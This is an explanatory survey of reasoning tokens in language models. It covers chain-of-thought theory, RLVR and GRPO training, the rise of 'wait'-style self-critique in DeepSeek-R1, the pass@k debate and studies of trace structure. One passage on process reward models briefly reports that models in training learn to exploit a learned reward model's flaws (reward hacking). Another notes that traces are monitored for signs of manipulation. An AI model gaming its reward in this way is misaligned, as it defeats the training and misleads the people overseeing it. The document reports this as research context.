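# Reasoning tokens and self-critique in reasoning models

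## What are reasoning tokens, and why does a model write them before answering?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It picks each token by reading all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. An ordinary chatbot built on such a model starts its answer with the first token it writes. Developers train a reasoning model to write intermediate text before the answer, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and checks results. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens.

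Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. In this field it means that a model writes out a step-by-step trace, without implying that the model reasons as people do. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) attach the same disclaimer to their term "thoughts" in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a study of the traces of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In their account, R1 differs from an ordinary model in what its text contains. An ordinary model may also write out a few steps, but it tends to follow a single approach and does not go back if that approach fails, whereas R1 tries several approaches, tests them, and drops some.

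### Why written steps help

Today's reasoning models are mostly transformers, networks that send text through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. A longer question gives each layer more text to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations that can build on one another in a single pass has the same limit for easy and hard questions. Writing tokens allows more serial computation, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass through the full stack. A trace of 500 tokens gives the model 500 passes in a row, each able to use the tokens written before it.

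*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out which problems the extra passes let a transformer solve. The number of tokens the transformer may write before answering depends on the length *n* of the question.

Earlier proofs showed that transformers without reasoning tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Under standard conjectures, that class excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and updates its state after each. Adding a number of tokens that grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n* helps little. If the number grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can simulate every finite-state machine. If it can grow as any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can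 solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal offer the intuition that each written token can serve as "a kind of recurrent state", a note of where the computation stands. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can.

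These theorems concern what some transformer with the right weights could do. They don't guarantee what any particular trained model can do, and their constructions use a slightly idealised architecture. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested trained models in *Ceiling of a Task*. In their main test, the model receives a list of moves, each rearranging five objects in one of 60 permitted ways, and must give the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole list. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result after every move scored 100% on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

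He and colleagues also trained models to do the task with no written steps, and the cap rose with the number of layers. A model with two layers kept track of only about the first 8 moves, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110.

Full-sized models depend on their traces too. He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their traces on competition mathematics, replaced the text with filler, and forced the models to answer. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points on one benchmark, MATH-500, and by as much as 82 on another. The models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems, so a fair number of those need no trace. The drop shows that these models rely on the text, but not that the problems can only be solved that way. That inference is weaker here than in the rearrangement task, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on such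 problems in principle.

On this account, the reasoning trace doesn't have to be readable or accurately show how the model got its answer. The model can use earlier tokens to continue a computation even if they don't explain it, and each forward pass also includes computation that isn't written down.

### A worked trace

For example, a model might be asked, "A workshop starts at 9:40 and has three 35-minute sessions, with a 10-minute break between sessions. When does it end?"

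| Text the model writes | What the passage is |
|---|---|
| Three sessions of 35 minutes make 105 minutes. | Ordinary step |
| Three breaks of 10 minutes make 30, so 135 minutes in all. 9:40 plus 135 minutes is 11:55. | A slip, then a candidate answer |
| Wait. The breaks come between sessions. Are there really three of them? | Self-critique: the doubt |
| 9:40 to 10:15, then 10:25 to 11:00, then 11:10 to 11:45. That is only two breaks. | Self-critique: the check |
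| So 105 plus 20 is 125 minutes, and the end is 11:45. | Self-critique: the correction, with a second candidate answer |
| The workshop ends at 11:45. | Final answer, after the trace has closed |

A candidate answer is any answer the model writes in the trace before its final answer, and this trace has two. Self-critique is any passage where the model questions, checks or revises its earlier steps.

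The written steps work here as the theory describes. Once "105 minutes" is in the text, later passes can read the figure instead of working it out again. But after the second row, the text also contains a plausible wrong answer, 11:55, which the model could have copied out. The model produced the useful intermediate result, the wrong one, and the doubt in the third row by the same mechanism, as tokens. The check was useful because it used a different method. Listing the clock times makes the breaks visible, whereas redoing the sum might have repeated the mistake.

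Real traces are longer and less tidy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes part of a trace from an early version of the model, which was working on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides, squares again, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, and later writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, so a reader cannot conclude from the word "Wait" alone that the model had made an error.

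### From a prompting trick to a standard feature

The practice began with prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that large models would write out reasoning steps if the prompt first showed them a few examples solved step by step. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its example gave only the answer, but when the example included steps, it worked through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The method more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, though it helped very little or did harm on the easiest one-step problems.

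Wei and colleagues ran two controls that help explain why the steps have to be text and have to come before the answer. When the models wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, they did about as well as with no steps at all, so writing more tokens was not enough. Writing the steps after the answer did not improve results either.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach its o1 model to write long traces without being prompted. It announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam during training. That training rewarded correct final answers and a set format, but did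 not reward or penalize the content of the trace. The method is now known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek also published the weights and let anyone read the traces, which OpenAI had not done for o1. In July 2026, Raschka called reasoning models a standard part of new releases. Developers can no longer switch the reasoning off on several of the latest models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

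### What users see

Most people who use a reasoning model never see its trace. OpenAI hid the raw text from the start and showed a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage, and safety. The company hoped to monitor traces for signs of problems such as manipulation, so it didn't want to train them to look acceptable, and it was unwilling to show customers the unpolished text.

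The other large American providers do something similar. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace. The customer gets either a summary written by a second model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. Google offers "thought summaries" of its Gemini models' raw reasoning text.

All three companies charge for the hidden tokens. Willison noted this in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* when o1 appeared, and it has not changed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, shows a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. The customer reads at most 162 tokens and pays for all 1,186. A harder request costs far more, since OpenAI says the number of reasoning tokens ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

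Hiding the trace also limits what outsiders can learn. A summary may keep the main ideas but omit abandoned answers or expressions of doubt. Researchers who want to count hesitations, or cut a trace short and see what the model answers, therefore need models with open traces, such as DeepSeek-R1 or the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues used. Much of the public evidence on self-critique comes from these models and may not apply to models that hide their traces.

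### Answers that a procedure can check

A short program could check the model's answer to the workshop question by working out the timetable and comparing the results. A task is verifiable if some procedure, called a verifier, can test whether its answers are correct. DeepSeek-AI used two kinds of verifier to train R1-Zero. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. There is no comparable verifier for a request to write a moving eulogy or a wise business plan.

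An external verifier's verdict does not come from the model under examination, so the fourth row of the workshop trace is a check but not an external one. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Prepared tests can fall short of this standard, because a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. A verifier that checks only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which one model had reached correct answers and found that two had done so by coincidence.

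In the workshop trace, the model appears to make a mistake, notice it and correct it, but it is hard to establish that this is what happened. Training rewarded right answers, so we need to explain how it produced a habit of doubting, and find out whether the doubt fixes errors more often than it spoils right answers. The model may also have settled on 11:45 before it wrote "wait", in which case the lines that follow only report a decision it had already made. Someone also has to decide how long the model should continue, since every extra token costs money and some make the answer worse. Finally, the example was convenient because its answer can be checked. Deliberation may help much less when the model has only a resemblance to an earlier case to go on, or when no external verifier can detect its mistakes.

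## How does training teach a model to question itself?

Training starts with a base model, a language model trained only on web pages, books and code. Given a maths problem, it often writes something like a solution, which is sometimes right. RLVR builds on these successes. The model writes several traces for the same problem, and a verifier checks only the final answer of each. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make traces like the successful ones more likely and traces like the failures less likely. The cycle repeats with new problems.

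*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 weight updates, each using 512 traces (16 for each of 32 problems). A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek-AI excluded mathematical proofs from the problem set because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

### Scoring a trace against its group

A bare 1 or 0 takes no account of how hard the problem was. DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each trace with the others for the same problem. The resulting score is the trace's advantage:

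advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 8 traces and 2 are right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right trace gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same sum for other groups of 8 gives:

| Right traces out of 8 | Advantage of a right trace | Advantage of a wrong trace |
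|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The update makes each token in a trace more likely, given the text before it, if the trace's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep the updates small.

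Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. When all 8 traces are right, or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem then has no effect on the weights, so a model learns nothing this way from problems it always solves or never solves. For this reason, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked how often base models got at least one answer right in eight tries before any reinforcement learning. All the models they tested succeeded often enough to give the training some correct answers to reinforce.

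### Why doubting can grow when nobody rewards it

Every token in a trace gets the same advantage, because the training program can't identify which line produced the answer. If a trace contains "Wait, let me check that" and ends with the right answer, those words become more likely along with everything else in the trace.

In the earlier group with 2 right traces out of 8, if 3 traces contain a doubt, including both right ones, the combined push on doubting is 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, so the model will doubt more often. If 4 traces contain a doubt and only 1 of them is right, the push is 1.73 − (3 × 0.58), or about zero, because those 4 traces succeeded a quarter of the time, the same rate as the whole group. Training therefore increases doubting if traces with doubts succeed more often than the average for the problem, and reduces it if they succeed less often.

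Training reinforces a phrase that merely tends to appear in successful traces as much as one that helped correct a mistake, so the growth of self-critique during training doesn't prove that it corrects errors.

Traces can also get longer for a reason unrelated to checking. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each trace's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong trace with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Long wrong traces are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and over many updates the model's wrong answers get longer. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing in this way and accuracy did not drop.

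R1-Zero's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared now and then between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this rise an "aha moment" and takes it as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop such strategies without being taught them.

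At update 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of a trace from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both trace length and accuracy jumped. The model began using the word "wait" much more often at about the same time, so the higher limit may explain some of that increase.

### Why DeepSeek-AI dropped rewards for single steps

DeepSeek-AI tried rewarding each good reasoning step rather than waiting for the final answer. It used a process reward model, a second network that scores intermediate steps, but abandoned it for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit the flaws of a learned reward model, a problem known as reward hacking, and retraining the reward model takes more computation.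 DeepSeek-AI grants that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but says they added too little in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

Self-critique makes it even harder to score the middle of a trace. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced, usually relies on a network that predicts from a partial trace how well it will end. DeepSeek-AI notes that this prediction becomes less feasible when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. If only the final answer is scored, a trace that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer earns the full reward, whereas a judge that scores each step could mark it down for the mistake.

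R1-Zero is a cleaner test than the released R1 of what reward alone can do, because R1 was also trained on examples. DeepSeek-AI had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, used these to prompt another model to rewrite more, and trained R1 to imitate the results before reinforcement learning began. It chose examples that included reflection and verification, and it warns that R1's "vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". It then trained several smaller models on about 800,000 samples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning. This kind of imitation is called distillation, and many of the open reasoning models that researchers study acquired self-critique this way.

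### Signs of the habit in base models

Self-reflection appeared even in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues gave the base model 500 maths problems and found a fair number of examples. In one response it broke off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that such text may come from the base model's training data, which included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of mathematics and code. To rule out reasoning copied from another model, DeepSeek-AI ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training. RLVR can therefore improve a model that never read a reasoning model's output. But the experiment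 measured accuracy rather than self-critique, and the base model had presumably read plenty of text in which people catch their own mistakes.

Spontaneous reflection can be very rare in base models. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports it in about 0.6% of cases for one pretrained model on MATH-500 problems. That may still be often enough for RLVR to reinforce it. At the same rate, about three of the 512 traces behind each R1-Zero update would include some reflection. If those three did better than average, the next batch would probably contain slightly more such traces.

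Models also develop the ability to recover from errors before reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 models from different points in pretraining. Each snapshot had to continue a chain of reasoning that contained a planted mistake and ended with the word "Wait,". The test used six sets of tasks, making 240 pairings of snapshot and task set. In 231 pairings, the model noticed and fixed at least one planted error. When the faulty reasoning was the model's own, it fixed at least one error in 154. Recovery improved with more pretraining. However, fixing at least one error is a low bar, and the test supplied the "Wait,". The results show that base models could often use a doubt once it was in the text, but not that they would raise one unprompted at the right moment.

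*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "Wait" through one base model's training and into the reasoning models built on it, and concludes that those models inherited self-questioning from the base model. It also cites contrary evidence from a report in which self-verification emerged when developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with about a trillion parameters. That report didn't say how often the base model already wrote such passages, so it can't establish whether they were new.

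### Why some base models improve and others stall

If RLVR can only amplify what the model already does, a base model that never checks its work should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

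Gandhi and colleagues then searched the traces for four behaviours: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and it improved as its checking and backtracking increased. This alone doesn't show that the behaviours caused the gains, since the two models differ in many other ways. To test whether they did, the researchers trained Llama on example traces that showed the behaviours and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

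In control experiments, Llama stayed at 30% to 35% when the example traces were empty or contained only placeholder tokens, so extra length didn't help. When every trace displayed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, Llama did just as well as with correct examples, so the search behaviours mattered more than the solutions. During reinforcement learning, checking and backtracking increased in the version of Llama that had seen all four behaviours, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined.

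Both models were small, and Countdown favours self-critique because it is hard to play well without trying combinations and rejecting them. A further experiment makes the finding less dependent on the game. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on ordinary mathematical web text selected to contain more of the four behaviours, and Llama then improved as much as Qwen did. Pretraining data can thus determine whether a model has a habit of self-critique for RLVR to amplify.

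### What changes inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the origins of backtracking in models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek-AI had made from it by distillation. They ran both models over the same traces and recorded the activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking passage. They then subtracted the average activation elsewhere to get a steering vector, a direction they could add to a model's activations while it wrote.

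Adding the vector made the reasoning model backtrack far more. A vector computed only from the base model's activations worked about as well as one from the reasoning model, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base-model vector also did not directly raise the probability of words like "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, perhaps a more abstract concept, and that later training connected it to backtracking.

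They studied only one model, which had learned by imitating R1's traces rather than through reinforcement learning. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can be only one part of the mechanism. Related work suggests that the necessary change can be small. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that adding trained steering vectors, without changing the rest of the network, can match the performance of a fully fine-tuned reasoning model.

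### Does RLVR add abilities or only make them reliable?

A habit that a model had before RLVR can still lead to new solutions after it. To test whether RLVR lets models solve problems that the base model can't, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. A large *k* makes it possible to detect problems that a model solves only rarely. If a model solves a problem in 1 of 100 tries on average, its pass@1 on that problem is 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%, because the chance of failing all 256 times is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%.

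Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won when each had one try. As *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. One of their runs trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set:

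| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it could solve a narrower range of problems at all. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and 4 more.

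Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, since AIME answers are whole numbers and a model with 256 or more tries may hit the right one by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 rarely solved GSM8K problems, the base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

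"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already reach, but doesn't extend its reasoning beyond them. A Qwen model distilled from R1's reasoning traces, however, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested (*k*), which suggests that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning that the student's own samples lack.

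Some of their own results are less clear-cut. After a short run, three of the six RL algorithms they compared left pass@256 on the 821 problems 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model's. The run in the table lasted 450 updates, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Pass@256 is also hard to use in practice, because someone has to pick the right answer out of 256. For a user who gets one answer, the rise from 10.2% to 28.3% is a real improvement.

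Later work disputes what the decline at large *k* means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, while others were no longer solved, and the losses increasingly cancelled the gains as training went on. The total can therefore fall even while the model is learning to solve new problems. The researchers also grouped problems by how many of 8 samples were right and limited training to one group. Training on problems with no right samples raised pass@256 above the base model's, and training on easier problems could lower it. Under the GRPO formula, 8 failures give no signal, so the gain presumably came from later attempts at those problems that happened to succeed.

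*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) gives a similar explanation for the conflicting results. It finds that RLVR leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model improves mostly on easy problems by relying on features it already has. Learning from hard problems can extend the range of problems it can solve, but it also forgets how to solve some easy ones. This forgetting hides the gain in heavily trained subjects, but pass@k can rise in subjects outside the training data, where the model forgets little.

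The lost problems matter to anyone who plans to sample many answers and check them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems a model solves only occasionally, and that these are the problems it tends to stop solving after training. Its remedy protects such problems during training, which preserves the range of problems the base model can solve but doesn't extend it.

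Two limits apply to the whole dispute. First, with a finite *k*, researchers can't distinguish "never" from "very rarely", because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries will usually fail all 256. If training makes that solution common, the two sides can still disagree about whether it is a new ability or an old one made reliable. Second, many of the experiments use Qwen models, whose developer hasn't disclosed the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 maths models scored about 60% higher, on average, when the prompt contained only the question than when it included the usual worked examples. They suspect that the pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) addresses this uncertainty by describing an open model family with published pretraining data and a set of RLVR problems that its developers checked for overlap with that data.

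Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed an earlier, smaller model from that family, OLMo-2-1B, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, although Yue and colleagues' account would predict a fall in pass@256. Bangera and Gupta still say that training only sharpened what the model knew, since it could already solve nearly all the problems. That fairly describes most of the set, but the share of problems it failed to solve in 256 tries also fell by more than two-fifths, from 5.5% to 3.1%.

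In their other experiment, they planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, with no meaningful improvement. In this small model, RLVR raised accuracy without making the internal signs of a mistake any clearer.

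## What does a model write when it argues with itself?

RLVR puts few constraints on what a model writes in its trace, but DeepSeek-R1's traces follow a regular structure. Marjanović and colleagues read traces by hand to develop a list of stages, then applied the list to 400 traces, 100 each from maths problems, questions that came with false or distracting information, sentences with confusing grammar, and harmful requests. GPT-4o labelled the stages using their rules and examples, and they checked the labels.

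A trace starts with a problem definition, in which R1 restates the question and what it needs to find. R1 then breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first candidate answer in the "bloom cycle". Reconstruction cycles may follow, in each of which R1 reconsiders something from the bloom cycle and sometimes reaches a new candidate answer. The trace ends with a final decision, which mostly restates R1's confidence. In the workshop trace, the steps that lead to 11:55 would be the bloom cycle, and the doubt, the check and the correction would be one reconstruction cycle.

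Many reconstruction cycles repeat earlier reasoning, a pattern Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and the task is to find the total. R1 reaches 3 in the bloom cycle. It then goes back over what "half that much" refers to three times, and gets 3 each time.

In other cycles, R1 tries something new. In a harder problem, eight people sit at a round table and three friends, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 treats the friends as a block and correctly gets 720 arrangements. In its second cycle it fixes Pierre's seat, puts the other two on either side of him, and gets 240, which counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle, a third of the total. It returns to 240 in cycle 13, drops an idea half-finished in cycle 18, and gets a third candidate answer, 480, in cycle 20.

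The bloom cycle is usually the longest. Later cycles tend to be shorter, though on maths problems a longer one appears roughly every five cycles, with a lot of variation.

R1 spends about the same amount of time defining the problem in all four tasks. Reconstruction varies most, taking up far more of the trace for maths and confusing grammar than for the other two tasks. Marjanović and colleagues also measured repetition as the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once, and found that it rises with the difficulty of the maths problem. But the tasks with the most reconstruction don't always have the most repetition, so you can't tell from the length of an argument how much of it is new.

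They are cautious about comparing this with human thought, because people often start with a quick guess, which R1 rarely does. They also don't regard R1's habit of re-examining points it has just confirmed as real monitoring of its progress. Some reasoning models may not follow this plan. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons in a similar way, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a very different pattern.

### Counting the signs of a conversation

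In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this back-and-forth helps make reasoning models accurate. They compare a trace to a conversation among people with different views. They leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that is simulating a group.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and instruction-following to six models. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The other four were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests but not to write long traces: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B shares one with QwQ, so these pairs are the natural comparisons.

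An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted four behaviours:

- **Question and answer:** the model poses a question and later answers it.
- **Shift of perspective:** it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** it disagrees with or corrects an earlier view, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** it combines conflicting views into one.

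The judge also counted twelve social roles, such as agreeing, disagreeing and asking for an opinion, taken from a scheme sociologists use to study small groups.

Kim and colleagues compared the counts from their AI judge, Gemini, with a person's. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for conflict, 0.74 for shifts, 0.66 for reconciliation and 0.63 for question and answer. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini more closely, at 0.80 to 0.91. The human comparison is the better test because two language models may make the same mistakes.

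The table gives the average number of times each behaviour appeared in a trace. Because longer traces have more room for each behaviour, the table also gives each reasoning model's lead after adjusting for the problem and trace length. The lead is the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that show the behaviour more than once.

| Behaviour | R1 | V3 | R1's adjusted lead | QwQ | Qwen-2.5-32B | QwQ's adjusted lead |
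|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 6.7 | 3.1 | +34.5 | 6.7 | 2.4 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 3.5 | 1.1 | +21.3 | 5.4 | 0.8 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 3.2 | 1.5 | +1.2 (not significant) | 5.3 | 1.0 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | 2.0 | 0.6 | +19.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | +34.4 |

Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.1 conflicts per trace and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 2.3. However, the smaller model's counts varied so widely that a few traces with very high counts may have raised its average.

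The results for conflict only partly support the paper's thesis. R1 writes about twice as many conflicts as V3, but its traces are also much longer, and at equal length the difference almost disappears. QwQ's lead remains after the same adjustment. So both pairs of models support the claim that reasoning models question themselves and change approach more often, but only the QwQ pair supports the claim that they contradict themselves more often at equal length.

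Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the distinct voices in each trace and describe each voice's personality and expertise. It found more varied voices in the reasoning models' traces. To validate the method, they removed the speaker labels from transcripts of 1,196 human debates, and the judge estimated the number of speakers well. But a trace, unlike a debate, has no true number of speakers to check the estimate against. The judge's instructions also list "wait" and "but" among the signs of a new voice, so a trace with many of those words will tend to get a higher count.

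### A contested trace and an uncontested one

One of the paper's examples is a chemistry question about a molecule that goes through four reactions. The model has to choose whether the final product has 10, 8, 7 or 4 chemically distinct hydrogen atoms. The answer depends largely on what an unfamiliar bromine compound turns into in the first reaction. The table paraphrases selected passages from R1 in order, with some of the judge's labels, beside all of V3's reasoning.

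| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge's labels for R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| The name suggests something like a benzene ring with bromine groups attached. | Shift, conflict | The first reaction probably joins the molecules or replaces a group. The product's exact structure is unclear. |
| This ring is not aromatic, so it differs from benzene. The groups must sit on the other two carbons. | Conflict, disagreement, backtracking | The acid removes one group. The structure is still complex. |
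| Chemists use compounds like this to make o-xylylene, a reactive molecule. | Conflict | The third step probably adds a sulphur group or oxidises the molecule. |
| But those compounds contain benzene and this one doesn't. Still, if it loses two molecules of hydrogen bromide, the result is o-xylylene. | Shifts, conflict, reconciliation | Heating probably gives a symmetric product. |
| Yes, that makes sense. The o-xylylene can now react with the other starting material. | Agreement, reconciliation | Given the symmetry, 8 is a reasonable estimate. |

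V3's answer is wrong, and the judge found no shifts, conflicts or disagreement in its trace. Kim and colleagues reasonably attribute the error to incomplete reasoning, because V3 never works out any chemical structure. But R1 also does far more chemistry than V3, so comparing the two is a weak test of whether arguing itself helps. The published excerpt of R1's trace stops at the second reaction, before any answer.

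In another pair from the same paper, by contrast, R1 and V3 chose similar words. The task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven voices in R1's trace, which contains more than a dozen rejected versions before the final one, "I hurled my hatred into the flames." V3 considered a few synonyms in one short paragraph and also chose "hurled" and "flames".

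### Does conflict cause accuracy?

Harder problems generally lead to more conflicts. R1 averaged about 6 conflicts per trace on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.5 on simple true-or-false expressions. But it also averaged 3.1 on a set of logical deduction puzzles that the judge rated the easiest of all, about as many as on hard probability problems.

Comparing traces with and without conflict would therefore confuse the effect of conflict with the effect of difficulty. Kim and colleagues avoid this by comparing different models' traces on the same problem, so difficulty, topic and wording can't explain the gaps between models. They also adjust for length, so the gaps can't be explained by longer traces containing more of everything. But reasoning models differ from instruction-tuned ones in many ways, and conflict could be a side effect of whatever makes reasoning models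 more accurate.

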